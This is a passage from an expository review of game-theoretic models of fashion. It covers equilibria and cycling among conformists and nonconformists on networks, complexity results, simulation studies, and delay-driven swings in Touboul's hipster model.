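Another repair keeps the count and changes the conformity payoff. If people care about the sum of their squared distances from their neighbours instead of their distance from the average, −L − λM is an exact potential. This works because both motives then grow with the number of neighbours at the same rate. A compromise between count and share, such as dividing the number of matches by the square root of a person's degree, doesn't work. People with fewer than 1/λ² neighbours would act as conformists and those with more as nonconformists.

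In a well-mixed population, choosing between the count and the share of matches only rescaled λ. On a network, the choice can determine whether an equilibrium exists, so an analyst needs a reason for choosing one over the other. Three matching shirts among 100 acquaintances might go unnoticed, while three among three would be hard to miss, which suggests that the share matters. But a wedding guest who finds someone else in the same dress may be just as annoyed at a large wedding as at a small one, which suggests that the count matters. The pilot study in which students chose among CDs and dish soaps doesn't settle the question, because it gave the students only percentages. A better test would compare people who have different numbers of acquaintances but see the same share of matches.

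### One-way links

Neither repair works when only one person in a link observes the other. On a mutual link, a match lowers both people's payoffs, and a single number can track the loss for both, but on a one-way link, the observed person can create or remove a match that has no effect on their own payoff.

Suppose Ann observes only Ben, Ben doesn't observe Ann, and λ is 1.5. Both start at 0. Ann moves to 1 and gains 0.5, then Ben moves to 1 and matches her again. Ann moves back to 0 and gains another 0.5, then Ben moves back too. Ben's gains and losses cancel because Ann's moves don't affect his payoff. Ann's gains sum to 1, so no positive weights can bring the total to zero. A single one-way link therefore rules out both an exact and a weighted potential, except in a game with two identities where the observer has exactly 1/λ neighbours and is always indifferent.

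People may still settle without such a potential. They always do if no chain of observation leads back to the person it started from. A singer who watches nobody keeps one style, the fans who watch only the singer adjust to it and stop, and then the people who watch those fans can stop too. If a chain closes into a ring, people may never settle.

The one-way ring of Ann, Ben and Cleo had no equilibrium when each of them only wanted a different colour of scarf from the person they watched. Golman and colleagues prove that it also has none when they have both motives, if λ is greater than 1. The penalty is λ for matching the person you watch, 1 for being one step away and 4 for being two steps away. Everyone's best reply is therefore to be exactly one step away from the person they watch, so they choose an odd number if that person's is even, and an even number if it is odd. Odd and even numbers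 work like the two scarf colours, so the three can never all be satisfied.

The same argument works if each identity is a list of numbers, such as a colour, because a single step switches the sum between odd and even. It also works inside a larger network, provided the three observe nobody else. If identities have several traits, λ must be greater than the number of traits. With two traits, matching on one of them lowers a person's payoff by only λ/2, so people are content to match until λ passes 2.

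Each person in this ring has one neighbour, so count and share are the same thing, and switching to the share changes nothing.

A ring of four does have an equilibrium. If the four people choose (0, 1, 0, 1), each is one step from the person they observe. The same alternation works in any ring with an even number of people, but not with an odd number.

Even in the ring of four, people may never find the equilibrium. Suppose each person observes the next one in the list, the last observes the first, and they start at (0, 1, 1, 0). If the second, fourth, first and third people switch in that order, each matches the person they observe when their turn comes, and so has a reason to switch. This leads to (1, 0, 0, 1), the starting arrangement with the two identities exchanged, and they can go on like this for ever. If the order were random, they would eventually stop.

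*Coordination Games on Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2016) shows that conformity alone can produce the same kind of endless switching. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are in their one-way ring and each wants only to match the person they observe. Ann wears a red scarf, and the other two wear blue. Cleo copies Ann and changes to red. Then Ann copies Ben and changes to blue, which leaves Cleo as the only one in red. If they keep taking turns in the order Cleo, Ann, Ben, red keeps moving round the ring and the switching never ends.

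This is a small exception to a claim in the abstract of *Hipsters and the Cool*, that reasonable adjustment always converges if people have no wish to be unique. Golman and colleagues correctly observe that when λ is 0, everyone having the same identity is an equilibrium on any network. But people won't necessarily reach that equilibrium, and this strict rotation of turns satisfies their definition of better-reply dynamics.

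Networks other than an isolated odd ring can also lack an equilibrium. Golman and colleagues generated a more realistic one-way network of eight people, each observing at most three others, with λ = 5 and eight identities. They checked all of the roughly 16.8 million possible sets of choices and found no equilibrium.

### Making every link mutual

In the 2019 version of their paper, Golman and colleagues tested how much the direction of links matters. They generated 100 one-way networks of 100 people, each with at most five neighbours, and set λ to 1.5 with one trait and 200 identities. Only about 0.1% of trials converged within 30,000 steps. When they made every link mutual and ran the game again, 98.7% of trials converged, and over 97% did so within 3,000 steps.

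The results above are consistent with this but didn't guarantee it. People in these simulations counted their matches, and some had more neighbours than others, so the potential functions for equal degrees and for shares don't apply. Setting λ to 1.5 probably helped, because at that value even someone with a single neighbour would rather be one step away than match. With two identities, everyone would then act as a nonconformist and the game would have a weighted potential. That argument doesn't hold with 200 identities, but the conflict in the star, where some people want to match and others want to get away, still doesn't arise.

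So the run doesn't show that mutual links are enough in general. A harder test would set λ between 1 divided by the largest degree and 1, where popular people and their less popular friends want different things. If people responded to the share of matches instead, every trial would converge given enough time.

### How hard it is to tell whether an equilibrium exists

When no potential function is available, it can be hard to tell whether a particular network has an equilibrium. Kun and colleagues prove that, for one-way networks, this problem is NP-complete in the game where people only want to differ, with any fixed number of colours greater than one. Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy, but nobody knows a method that can quickly decide, for every network, whether one exists. Such a method would also quickly solve many other problems that have long resisted fast solutions.

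For two colours, their proof uses the ring of three as a building block. One member of the ring also observes two outsiders. If the outsiders wear the same colour, that member chooses the other colour whatever happens in the ring, and the remaining two can then settle. If the outsiders wear different colours, their effects cancel out and the ring never settles. Kun and colleagues connect the outsiders to a larger network so that they can wear the same colour only if the larger network has a solution to a problem known to be NP-complete. Deciding whether the ring can settle is then at least as hard as solving that problem.

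The two-colour result applies directly to the identity game with two identities and λ above 1, because every player who observes others then wants to be in the minority. Players who respond to the share of matches have the same preference, so the problem is no easier.

The same difficulty can arise when people want only to match, if they don't all have the same options. In the game that Apt and colleagues study, each person has their own set of available colours, as when a school or employer forbids some of them. They give an example with nine people and three colours that has no equilibrium, and prove that deciding whether one exists is again NP-complete.

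With only two colours, matching always has an equilibrium that is easy to find. People first switch from red to blue, one at a time, until nobody else gains by switching. Then they switch from blue to red in the same way. Each switch to red makes blue less attractive to everybody else, so nobody in red will want to switch to blue.

Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is also hard when links are mutual and the network contains fixed conformists and nonconformists. Cao and colleagues credit this result to Cao and Yang, and Kun and colleagues give a simpler proof. The result doesn't automatically extend to the identity game, where a person's degree determines how they act and a modeller can't assign types freely.

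It is still easy to determine whether an equilibrium exists if the links are mutual and contain no loops, as in the star. Pei and colleagues start with the people at the edges and work inwards. For each person, they list the choices that would leave everyone further out satisfied, given what the next person inwards chooses. When they reach the last person, either some choice works for the whole network or there is no equilibrium. If the number of options and the largest degree are fixed, the work grows only in proportion to the number of people. They designed the method for conformists, nonconformists and people who never change, but it also works for the identity game, because it requires only that each person's payoff depend on their own and their neighbours' choices.

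## Simulating the dynamics when there may be no equilibrium

Nobody knows a quick way to decide whether an equilibrium exists on a large one-way network. An analyst can instead simulate people playing the game and see whether they stop changing their choices. Golman and colleagues ran 2,250 such simulations on networks of 100 people, and in about seven in ten, people were still changing their choices when the simulation ended.

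### Growing the networks

They adapted their networks from the model in Jin, Girvan and Newman's *The structure of growing social networks*. In that model, friendships are mutual, people with a friend in common are likely to meet, nobody can have more than a set number of friends, and friendships sometimes end. These rules are enough to produce tight communities. In one network of 250 people with at most five friends each, two friends of the same person were also friends with each other 53% of the time, compared with about 2% in a random network.

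Golman and colleagues made the links one-way. Their networks begin with 100 people who observe nobody, and the program repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Pick three pairs of people at random. In each pair, the first person begins to observe the second. If the first already does so, or has no room for another neighbour, the second begins to observe the first, if they can.
2. Look for openings of the following kind. Ann observes Ben, and either Ben observes Cleo or Cleo also observes Ben, so Ann might come across Cleo. Pick a fraction r of these openings at random, and let Ann begin to observe Cleo if she has room.
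3. Break 0.5% of all links, rounded up.

The sample has 25 networks, one for each combination of r (0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 or 1) and the largest number of people anyone could observe (3, 4, 5, 6 or 7). A higher r gives a more tightly clustered network. There is no limit on how many people can observe the same person.

These rules can leave someone with nobody to observe, which makes their payoff undefined. Anyone repeating the work should check for this or use the original networks, which are public along with the code.

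### Running the game

Each population played the game with each of three sets of possible identities: one trait described by a number from 0 to 99, one trait described by two numbers from 0 to 9, and two separate traits, each described by a number from 0 to 9. All three sets allow 100 different identities, enough for everyone to be unique. The values of λ were 0.5, 1.5 and 5. Ten runs for each combination of network, identity set and λ make 750 runs for each λ.

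Everyone starts with a random identity. At each step, the program picks one person at random, who searches for an identity that would raise their payoff and switches if there is one. Every 1,000 steps, the program checks whether anybody could still gain. If nobody can, the population has settled. Otherwise, the program stops after 1,000,000 steps, when each person has had about 10,000 turns. This limit is 500 times as long as any well-mixed population needed to settle.

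People take any better reply, not necessarily the best one, and this matters more when λ is high. Suppose Ann observes only Ben and matches him. If λ is 0.5, she has no better reply. If λ is 1.5, she has two, one step up and one step down. If λ is 5, she has four, because the penalty is 4 for being two steps away and 5 for matching. She is then as likely to move two steps away as one.

Golman and colleagues expect their results to hold for other better-reply rules, because all such rules have the same resting points. This is a good argument about where people can stop, but a weaker one about how often they stop or how far they move before then, since a population that always chose best replies would make fewer long jumps.

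### How often people settled

| λ | Runs that settled | On which networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 514 of 750 (68.5%) | Almost always with a limit of 3 or 4 neighbours, usually not with 7 |
| 1.5 | 135 of 750 (18%) | Usually on four of the five with a limit of 4, occasionally on a few others |
| 5 | 10 of 750 (1.3%) | On one network with a limit of 4, and only with the 0 to 99 scale |

The effect of λ is large, but the effect of the number of neighbours is harder to judge. At λ = 0.5, populations settled more often with a limit of 6 than with a limit of 5, and at λ = 1.5 they settled more often with a limit of 4 than with a limit of 3. These could be real effects or quirks of particular networks. Ten runs on the same network give a lot of information about that network but little about others with the same settings, so for this purpose the sample is 25 networks, not 2,250 runs.

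Tight clustering might sometimes help people settle. If each person can observe at most 4 others, five people who all observe one another can't observe anyone else. They form a small well-mixed population with its own potential function, so they always settle. But the same is true of four people with a limit of 3, so this doesn't explain why 4 was special.

In the 2019 runs described earlier, also with λ = 1.5, 99.9% of populations failed to settle. The longer cutoff in 2021 probably explains little of the difference, because populations that settle tend to do so early. The choice of networks probably explains more, since every network in 2019 had a limit of 5. If populations had always settled on the four networks with a limit of 4 where they usually did, those networks would account for 120 of the 135 successes in 2021, leaving 15 among the other 630 runs. In the 2019 preprint, Golman and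 colleagues said that widespread failure to settle was robust to changes in the number of neighbours and held for any λ above 1. The later results suggest that this claim was too strong.

### Telling slow from stuck

A population that is still changing after a million steps may have no equilibrium, may have one it can no longer reach, or may need more time.

A map with a point for every complete set of choices and an arrow for every better reply can separate these cases. An equilibrium is a point with no arrows leading out. Game theorists call a game weakly acyclic if every point has a path to an equilibrium, and *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) describes this property as necessary for best replies to reach an equilibrium from every starting point. In a weakly acyclic game, people who choose at random among their better replies will eventually reach an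 equilibrium. A population that never settles must therefore have entered a region of the map with no path to one.

Such a region can exist even when the game has equilibria. Suppose seven people choose between identities 0 and 1, with λ = 1.5, so each wants to be in the minority among the people they observe. Ann, Ben and Cleo form the one-way ring that never settles in isolation, but Ann also observes Dan and Eve. Dan and Fay observe each other, and so do Eve and Gus.

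Dan and Fay soon choose different identities, as do Eve and Gus, and none of the four has a reason to change again. Dan and Eve then have the same role as the two outsiders in the proof by Kun and colleagues, so the ring settles if their identities match and cycles forever if they differ. From a random start, each outcome has probability one half.

So a network can settle in some runs and not in others, however long the runs last. Golman and colleagues suggest that this kind of trap may explain the networks with mixed results. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (2025) also notes that players who want to differ from their neighbours can get stuck in a cycle even when an equilibrium exists. Because the game has a potential function when links are mutual and equal, this can happen only if some links are one-way or unequal.

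Traps would be a minor concern if they were rare, as they are in random games. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) studied games in which each player ranks the outcomes at random, with no ties. They proved that if such a game has a pure equilibrium and many players compared with the number of options, people can almost always reach every equilibrium from anywhere else on the map.

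This is weak reassurance for identity games, where ties are common because one step up is often as good as one step down. The simulations also had as many identities as people, and Johnston and colleagues report that traps don't become negligible when the number of players is fixed and the number of options grows. Their theorem also doesn't cover how long it would take to reach an equilibrium.

### What the share of satisfied people reveals

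Golman and colleagues also recorded how many people had no better reply every 1,000 steps. Most populations that settled did so quickly, but a few took much longer. In populations that did not settle, the share of people with no better reply rose and fell without a clear trend, and for many settings it seemed to stay well below 100%.

A population can have a high share of satisfied people without being close to settling. In the seven-person example, when the ring can't settle, six of the seven people are satisfied almost all the time, but whenever the seventh switches, somebody else becomes dissatisfied.

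A low share is more informative, but about how quickly the population might reach an equilibrium rather than whether it can. As a rough guide, suppose each of 100 people is satisfied independently of the others. If the usual share is 90%, all 100 are satisfied at once about one time in 38,000, so a million steps would offer many chances. If the usual share is 80%, it happens about one time in five billion, so the population would probably still be changing at the cutoff even if it could reach an equilibrium.

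Only an exhaustive search can prove that a network has no equilibrium. The search of the eight-person network proved this. That network came from the same recipe as the larger ones, with r = 1, so the recipe can produce a network with no equilibrium, but this one case doesn't show how often it does. An exhaustive search is impractical with 100 people, because even if they used only four identities, there would be about 10⁶⁰ sets of choices to check.

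Other checks need less computation. If any run on a network settles, that network has an equilibrium for that λ and identity set, so any run that doesn't settle must be slow or trapped. An analyst could restart such a run many times from its final state, with different random moves. If some restarts settle, the run was only slow, and if none do, a trap is more likely, though not certain. It would also help to start at the known equilibrium, change one person's identity and see whether the population returns to it.

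For many purposes the distinction doesn't matter. If people reconsidered their look once a day, 10,000 turns would take 27 years, and few fashions have that long to settle.

### How close people stay to those they observe

People who start at random points on a scale from 0 to 99 are on average about 25 points from the middle. After 10,000 simulation steps, they are usually within one or two points of everybody else.

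| λ | Average distance from the population's average | Average distance from neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.25 |

As expected, a stronger wish to stand out produces more variety. At the two higher values of λ, people also resemble those they observe more than they resemble the whole population, as friends do in real life.

At λ = 0.5 this reverses with all three identity sets. Golman and colleagues note that these populations have little diversity. The earlier result for two identities suggests a fuller explanation. When identities are this close together, avoiding matches makes people less like their neighbours than like the population as a whole. At λ = 0.5, anyone with more than two neighbours wants to be in the local minority. Suppose Ann observes three people at 0 and one at 1. Her payoff is −1.5625 at 0 and −1.0625 at 1,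 so she chooses 1. She is then 0.75 from her neighbours' average, but only 0.5 from the population's average if the population is split evenly between 0 and 1.

All these differences are statistically significant, but significance doesn't measure their size. The tests, which Golman and colleagues describe in their 2020 working paper, use about 250,000 pairs of distances on the 0 to 99 scale for each λ. That is roughly ten times the number of simulated people, so the tests seem to count each person repeatedly, and they treat people on the same network as independent. With so many measurements, even the gap of 0.02 at λ = 0.5 is significant. The gaps of 0.14 and 0.20 at higher values of λ are more interesting, though still small on a scale of 100.

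### Whether changes build into trends

Fashion involves trends as well as constant change. A style that is rising this month is more likely than not to rise next month too. Golman and colleagues call this momentum, and they measured it on the 0 to 99 scale by multiplying each change by each of the next 100 changes and taking the average. If Ann moves up one step and Ben later moves up two, the product is 2, and if Ben moves down two instead, it is −2. A step at which nobody moves contributes zero. A positive average means that changes tend to continue in the same direction.

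Average momentum was positive on every network, but it was only 0.0096, against a standard deviation of 0.31. It rose with λ and with the limit on neighbours, which makes sense because people who hate matching make bigger jumps, and each jump affects more observers in a network with more links. But these two settings and r together explained only 0.02% of the variation.

That figure may understate how much the settings matter. The regression used 6,675,000 individual time steps, and what happens in any one step is mostly chance. Comparing the averages of the 750 runs would be a fairer test.

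In repeated runs, one network with a limit of 6 and r = 0.1 had much stronger momentum than the rest. When Golman and colleagues grew another network with the same settings, the effect disappeared, and average momentum was 0.006. They found nothing unusual in the structure of the first network.

They also hoped to learn what kind of network helps trends spread. Clustering should help if people need to see several friends adopt a style before adopting it themselves, but hinder if one friend is enough. They found no significant linear effect of r. Momentum was strongest at an intermediate level of clustering, but that may be entirely due to the one odd network.

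### Letting people choose whom to observe

In real life, someone surrounded by people in the same jacket can buy another jacket or spend time with other people. Golman and colleagues allow both kinds of change in a further model. It has 100 people, ten identities numbered 0 to 9, and a limit of five neighbours per person. At each step, one person considers either a random new identity or a new neighbour, with equal probability. A person who already has five neighbours must drop one to add another. People accept a change only if it raises their payoff, except that they always accept their first neighbour.

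People mostly consider friends of friends. The chance that Ann considers observing Cleo is proportional to

1 + 2000 × (number of connections through others)

where a connection is someone Ann observes who either observes Cleo or is observed by her. If Ann has five neighbours and only one of the other 94 people has such a connection to her, she considers that person about 96% of the time.

With up to 2,000,000 steps, 7 of 30 runs settled at λ = 0.5, and none of the 60 runs at higher values did. This resembles the result for fixed networks, but here an equilibrium exists at all three values of λ. In one such equilibrium, 50 people are at 4 and 50 are at 5, and each observes five people at the other position. Everyone's payoff is −1. Ann, at 4, would gain nothing by moving to 6 and would lose by moving anywhere else. If she replaced one neighbour with someone at 4, her distance penalty would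 fall from 1 to 0.64, but the match would lower her payoff by λ, which is at least 0.5. She therefore has no better reply, and neither does anyone else. The 83 runs that didn't settle were either trapped or needed more steps.

People also split into groups with no links between them. The average identities of different groups tended to be further apart than identities within a group, so people resembled their neighbours much more than on the fixed networks, even at λ = 0.5. People choosing similar company may not be the only cause of the separation, because Jin and colleagues found that communities can separate completely in a model where people have no styles, simply because friends introduce friends. To find out how much the preferences add, one could run the model again with people accepting new neighbours regardless of payoff.

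Momentum looked much stronger here, although the measure was different. Across whole populations, 59% of changes went in the same direction as the change before, compared with 99.4% within the largest connected group after the first 10,000 steps. These figures are compatible if groups move independently. Successive changes in different groups would then agree half the time by chance, so the overall figure would be 59% if a little under one in five successive pairs came from the same group.

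A trend can't continue forever on a scale with ten positions. Even at 99.4%, the direction reverses about once in every 170 changes, which in a group of 50 people is between three and four changes per person. This is closer to a fashion cycle than anything on the fixed networks.

### What this says about fashion

The simulations make a good case that people who want both to fit in and to stand out can keep changing indefinitely, or at least for a very long time, without new styles arriving from outside or an upper class to imitate. They are less convincing as a model of fashion cycles. In the example illustrated in Golman and colleagues' 2019 preprint, everybody was using only four of the 200 available identities (0 to 3) within a few hundred steps, and they kept switching among them. Styles can gain and lose followers this way, but the population rarely adopts a new one. A stronger test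 would track each identity's popularity over time and compare the size and length of its booms with those of real fashions.

One-way observation seems essential to the result on fixed networks. Almost every population settled when the links became mutual, and other models give similar results. *The Geometry of Cyclical Social Trends* (2024) describes people who move towards their neighbours' opinions but are pushed apart when they get too close. They always come to rest, still disagreeing, when influence is mutual, so opinions can keep cycling only if some influence is one-way. Bayer, Kozics and Szőke (2021), in *Best-response dynamics in directed network games*, studied how much people contribute to goods that others also enjoy. They found that best replies can cycle if influence runs one way round a loop, but not if links are mutual, and that people settle if there are no loops.

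How far this applies to a real fashion therefore depends on who watches whom. A school class, where most pupils can see one another, should settle more easily than an audience that follows performers who also follow other performers. But endless change isn't by itself evidence of one-way observation, because even a well-mixed population can keep changing when people move simultaneously.

The simulated people are also short-sighted, in that they don't consider how others will respond. Foresight wouldn't stop the switching in the ring of three, though. Suppose again that there are two identities and λ is 1.5. If Ann stops switching while she matches Ben, the other two settle and her payoff stays at −1.5. If all three keep switching, each matches about a third of the time, for an average payoff of about −1.17. That is better for Ann, so she would keep switching even if she were far-sighted.

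Adding a cost of changing makes more difference. Suppose people switch only when the gain exceeds the cost. Ann gains only 0.5 when she stops matching Ben, so any cost above 0.5 ends the movement in the ring. When λ is 5, the cost would have to exceed 4. On this account, endless change is most likely where people care a lot about being different and can change easily, as with slang or profile pictures, and least likely where change is hard, as with tattoos.

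## Populations that mix conformists and nonconformists

In the identity game, each person wants both to fit in and to stand out. Other modellers give each person just one of these wishes, so all the tension is between people. Conformists want to match the majority, and nonconformists, whom some papers call rebels or hipsters, want to differ from it.

The smallest mixed population has one conformist, Al, and one nonconformist, Bea. When each chooses between two scarf colours, they are playing matching pennies, a game in which two players each put down a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ.

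| | Bea wears red | Bea wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Al wears red** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Al wears blue** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A conformist paired with a nonconformist, the pair that failed the earlier four-step test for a potential function, has no pure Nash equilibrium, because one of them always wants to switch. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, each wearing red half the time. Two friends who can see each other's scarves are more likely to keep switching than to choose at random, which makes more sense for a goalkeeper facing a penalty. Pairs of the same type do have pure equilibria. *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions* points out that two conformists play a coordination game and two nonconformists play an anti-coordination game.

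### Ten people and two colours

Suppose that seven conformists and three nonconformists all observe one another. Each person compares how many of the other nine wear red and how many wear blue. A conformist is therefore content only if their own colour has a majority among all ten people, while a nonconformist is content unless their own colour has that majority.

Red and blue can't both be ahead, so in equilibrium all seven conformists wear the same colour, say red. Red then leads by at least four, so all three nonconformists wear blue. None of them wants to match the others, but each matches only two people in blue and would match seven in red. An observer might mistake them for a group with its own uniform.

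With three conformists and seven nonconformists, there is no equilibrium. In equilibrium, the conformists' colour would have to be ahead, and in a group of ten it would lead by at least two. No nonconformist would then stay in it, so only the three conformists would be left, too few to put it ahead.

This group can cycle. Suppose five people are in each colour, with all three conformists and two nonconformists in red. Each conformist sees four others in red and five people in blue, so the conformists move to blue one after another, and blue leads by eight to two. Three nonconformists then leave blue for red. Each colour has five people again, but the conformists are now in blue, and the same moves can happen with the colours swapped.

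Pei and colleagues prove that, with two options and a well-mixed population of conformists and nonconformists, an equilibrium exists only if conformists outnumber nonconformists or the total number of people is odd. An eleventh person of either type would allow an equilibrium with six people in one colour and five in the other, although none of the six would lose anything by switching. Predicting a real group's fashions from whether its membership is odd or even would be rash, so the majority condition is more useful.

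Their results for more than two options show how much the problem depends on having only two. The table applies these results to the group of three conformists and seven nonconformists.

| Colours available | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 3 | Three conformists and one nonconformist in one colour, three nonconformists in each of the others |
| 4 | None |
| 5 or more | Three conformists in one colour, at most two nonconformists in any other |

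With five colours, the nonconformists can spread out so thinly that three conformists are enough to make a style the most popular.

### Who is linked to whom

Networks of only conformists or only nonconformists settle much more reliably than mixed ones. In *Fashion and Homophily* (2018), Zhang, Cao and colleagues find that the network game has an exact potential if everyone is of the same type. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao showed in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions* (2016) that everyone in such a network ends up satisfied, even if people differ in how easily they change. One conformist might take up a style when a fifth of her friends have it, while another waits for half. The result holds for any thresholds and any network shape, even if several people sometimes decide at once.

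This contrasts with the game of mixed motives, where two people with different values of λ can keep adjusting to each other forever. The result requires mutual links, since three nonconformists in a one-way ring never settle. Ramazi and colleagues conclude that irregular networks and varied thresholds cannot cause cycles on their own, and that something else must be involved, such as imitation or the presence of both conformists and nonconformists.

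When both types are present, the equilibria depend heavily on homophily, people's tendency to link with their own type. Suppose three conformists and three nonconformists sit round a table, and each observes the people on either side and chooses red or blue. If the types alternate, every link joins a conformist to a nonconformist. By the counting argument in an earlier section, everyone in equilibrium would have to match exactly one neighbour. Each nonconformist would then sit between two conformists in different colours, so the three conformists would need three colours. Since there are only two, no choice of colours is an equilibrium.

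If the same people sit with the three conformists together instead, the conformists can all wear red and the nonconformists can wear blue, red and blue in order. Nobody then wants to change colour.

Zhang and colleagues analyse this effect with a homophily index, which measures how segregated the types are. According to Pei and colleagues' summary of this work, an equilibrium exists if every conformist has enough conformist neighbours, or if every nonconformist has enough nonconformist neighbours. For conformists, half is enough, a condition that *Robustness of Nash Equilibria in Network Games* (2020) calls cohesiveness. If the types have no links with each other, each has its own potential function, so both groups settle. If they have links, people may fail to reach an equilibrium that exists. For instance, the well-mixed group of seven conformists and three nonconformists might start with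 four conformists and one nonconformist in red and the other five people in blue. One conformist moves from red to blue, and then one nonconformist moves from blue to red. Each colour has five people again, but red now has the mix of types that blue had before, so the same two moves can follow in the opposite direction. If people keep moving in this order, the group never settles.

A third colour helped the group of ten, but it can eliminate the equilibrium when people sit round a table. Eight people, alternating between conformists and nonconformists, have an equilibrium with two colours but none with three. With three colours, a nonconformist can always choose one that neither neighbour is wearing. A conformist between two nonconformists would then match nobody, and so would switch to copy one of them. Pei and colleagues prove that with three or more options, people in a ring have an equilibrium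 if and only if every conformist has a neighbour who is also a conformist or who never changes.

They also prove that equilibria become very unlikely in large random networks containing conformists, nonconformists and people who never change. Suppose Al and Bea are linked, and each also observes two people who never change, one in red and one in blue. The influences of those two people cancel out, so Al and Bea are again playing matching pennies, and the whole network has no equilibrium. A large enough network almost certainly contains a pair like this.

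The theorem is less dramatic than it sounds, because one pair of people who keep changing their choices is enough to rule out an equilibrium, even if everyone else has settled. It also assumes that a person's type is independent of their position in the network, which excludes homophily.

### When news of a trend arrives late

So far, people have reacted to what others are wearing now. Touboul (2014), in *The hipster effect*, examines what happens when they react to what others were wearing some time ago. In this model a large well-mixed population chooses between two styles, and a share q of the people are nonconformists. People switch at random moments, and they do so more often when they dislike the trend they perceive. Let z be the share of people in red minus the share in blue, and let τ (tau) be the delay before anyone notices a change. Then

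dz/dt = −2[z(t) + (2q − 1) tanh(βz(t − τ))]

The function tanh turns the perceived lead into a pull between −1 and 1. As in logit choice, a larger β means that people respond more sharply. The factor 2q − 1, the share of nonconformists minus the share of conformists, appears because the two types respond to the same perceived lead in opposite ways.

Without a delay, a population with a nonconformist majority stays close to an even split between the two styles. Individuals keep switching, as in the group of ten, but in a large population their moves cancel out. A conformist majority settles mainly on one style if β is above 1/(1 − 2q), and the nonconformists then lean towards the other. With 30% nonconformists (q = 0.3), β has to exceed 2.5.

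A delay can make the whole population swing back and forth. Write K for β(2q − 1), the strength of the population's net opposition to a trend. The swings begin if K is greater than 1, which requires a nonconformist majority, and if the delay is longer than

τ_c = [π − arctan(√(K² − 1))] / (2√(K² − 1))

| K | Shortest delay that causes swings |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.96 |
| 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.24 |

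The unit of time is the average wait between one person's switches when the two styles are equally popular. At K = 2, swings therefore begin once news is delayed by about 60% of that wait. Just above this threshold, a full swing from red to blue and back takes about three times as long as the delay.

Suppose red gets slightly ahead by chance. After a delay, the nonconformists notice and begin switching to blue. Blue overtakes red, but the nonconformists are still reacting to outdated information in which red leads, so they keep switching to blue. By the time they notice blue's lead, most of them are wearing blue, and they all start to switch back. They look alike at each moment because they are all avoiding the same outdated majority. The conformists follow that majority, which weakens the swings, and if conformists outnumber nonconformists, a delay can't start the swings.

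Touboul simulated 1,000 people with K = 2, once with only nonconformists and once with conformists making up a third of them. In both cases, the theory predicts that the swings start at a delay between 0.5 and 0.7, two of the simulated values.

The swings also require people's information to be out of date by similar amounts. In another version of the model, nonconformists live around a circle, and news takes longer to reach people farther away. They swing together when the circle is of medium length, but not when it is very short, because news arrives too quickly, or very long, because it arrives at too many different times.

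The model also has only two styles, so everyone who leaves red must go to blue. With dozens of styles, the people leaving might choose different ones, and it would be harder to argue that nonconformists end up looking the same.

### How a few nonconformists can change which product wins

Some choices are harder to undo than fashions in clothes. *Hipsters on networks* (Juul and Porter, 2019) models two competing products, A and B, that people adopt once and never give up. One person starts with A. Others adopt a product once a large enough share of their neighbours have adopted either one. Conformists choose the product that is more common among their neighbours, while nonconformists choose whichever was less popular in the whole population τ time steps earlier. B first appears when a nonconformist adopts it.

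Suppose ten people stand in a line, the person at one end starts with A, and one of the other nine is a nonconformist. A spreads along the line until it reaches the nonconformist, who picks B. The next person's only neighbour with a product has B, so B spreads to the end of the line. If the nonconformist is equally likely to be in any of the nine places, five of the ten people end up with B on average, compared with none if there were no nonconformist.

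Larger networks have many paths around any one person, so B needs a larger share of nonconformists to catch up with A. The table gives this share, averaged over 200 simulations for each setting.

| Network | People | Links per person | Nonconformists needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, equal degrees | 10,000 | 3 | About 6% |
| Random, unequal degrees | 10,000 | 5 on average | About 7% |
| Random, equal degrees | 10,000 | 5 | About 9% |
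| Facebook friendships at Northwestern University, 2005 | 10,537 | 92 on average | About 20% |

The figure for the Facebook network applies to delays of three steps or more, and shorter delays require more nonconformists.

B wins clearly only if the nonconformists' information is also out of date. When they know the population's choices at the previous step (τ = 1), they start choosing A as soon as B takes the lead, so the products end up with about equal shares. With a longer delay, they go on choosing B after it has overtaken A, and their neighbours copy them. At τ = 6, B's average share reached more than 80% on the networks with five links each and about 90% on the Facebook network. The same overshoot occurs in Touboul's model, but here nobody can switch back after choosing.

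Juul and Porter suggest that their model may help explain the success of anti-establishment choices in elections. The model seems better suited to competition between two new products, because A has a head start of only one person. When they gave A 150 initial adopters, only 1.5% of the population, on the network where each person has three links, the share of nonconformists that B needed at τ = 6 rose from about 6% to about 13%. A party or brand that half the population already supports would have a far larger advantage, and its supporters could change their minds.

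These figures are averages, and runs with the same settings often ended very differently, because a nonconformist who adopts early influences many more people than one who adopts late. Juul and Porter left out runs in which fewer than a tenth of the people adopted anything, so their percentages apply only to products that catch on.

*Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences* models a choice between an established option and a new one, such as petrol and electric cars. People have their own preferences, which can change as the options get cheaper or better. Conformists may stay with the old option because their neighbours do, even after they have come to prefer the new one. Anticonformists are more willing to leave a popular option, which can help start the switch to the new one.

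### Class-based imitation and flight

Simmel's account of fashion also involves a chase, in which the lower classes copy the upper classes and the upper classes move on. But each class responds to the other rather than to the population as a whole, which affects whether the chase can last.

Touboul's equations can represent this because they let people give different weights to different types. Suppose there is no delay, lower-class people care only about matching the upper class, and upper-class people care only about differing from the lower class. Any swings then die out, and each class ends up evenly split between the two styles. But if lower-class people copy one another as well as the upper class, a style can stay popular after the upper class has begun to leave it. If the two classes are the same size, the lower class gives everyone equal weight, and the upper class ignores its own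 members, lasting swings begin when β exceeds 4. On these assumptions, Simmel's cycle occurs only if people learn of others' choices after a delay or lower-class people also copy one another.

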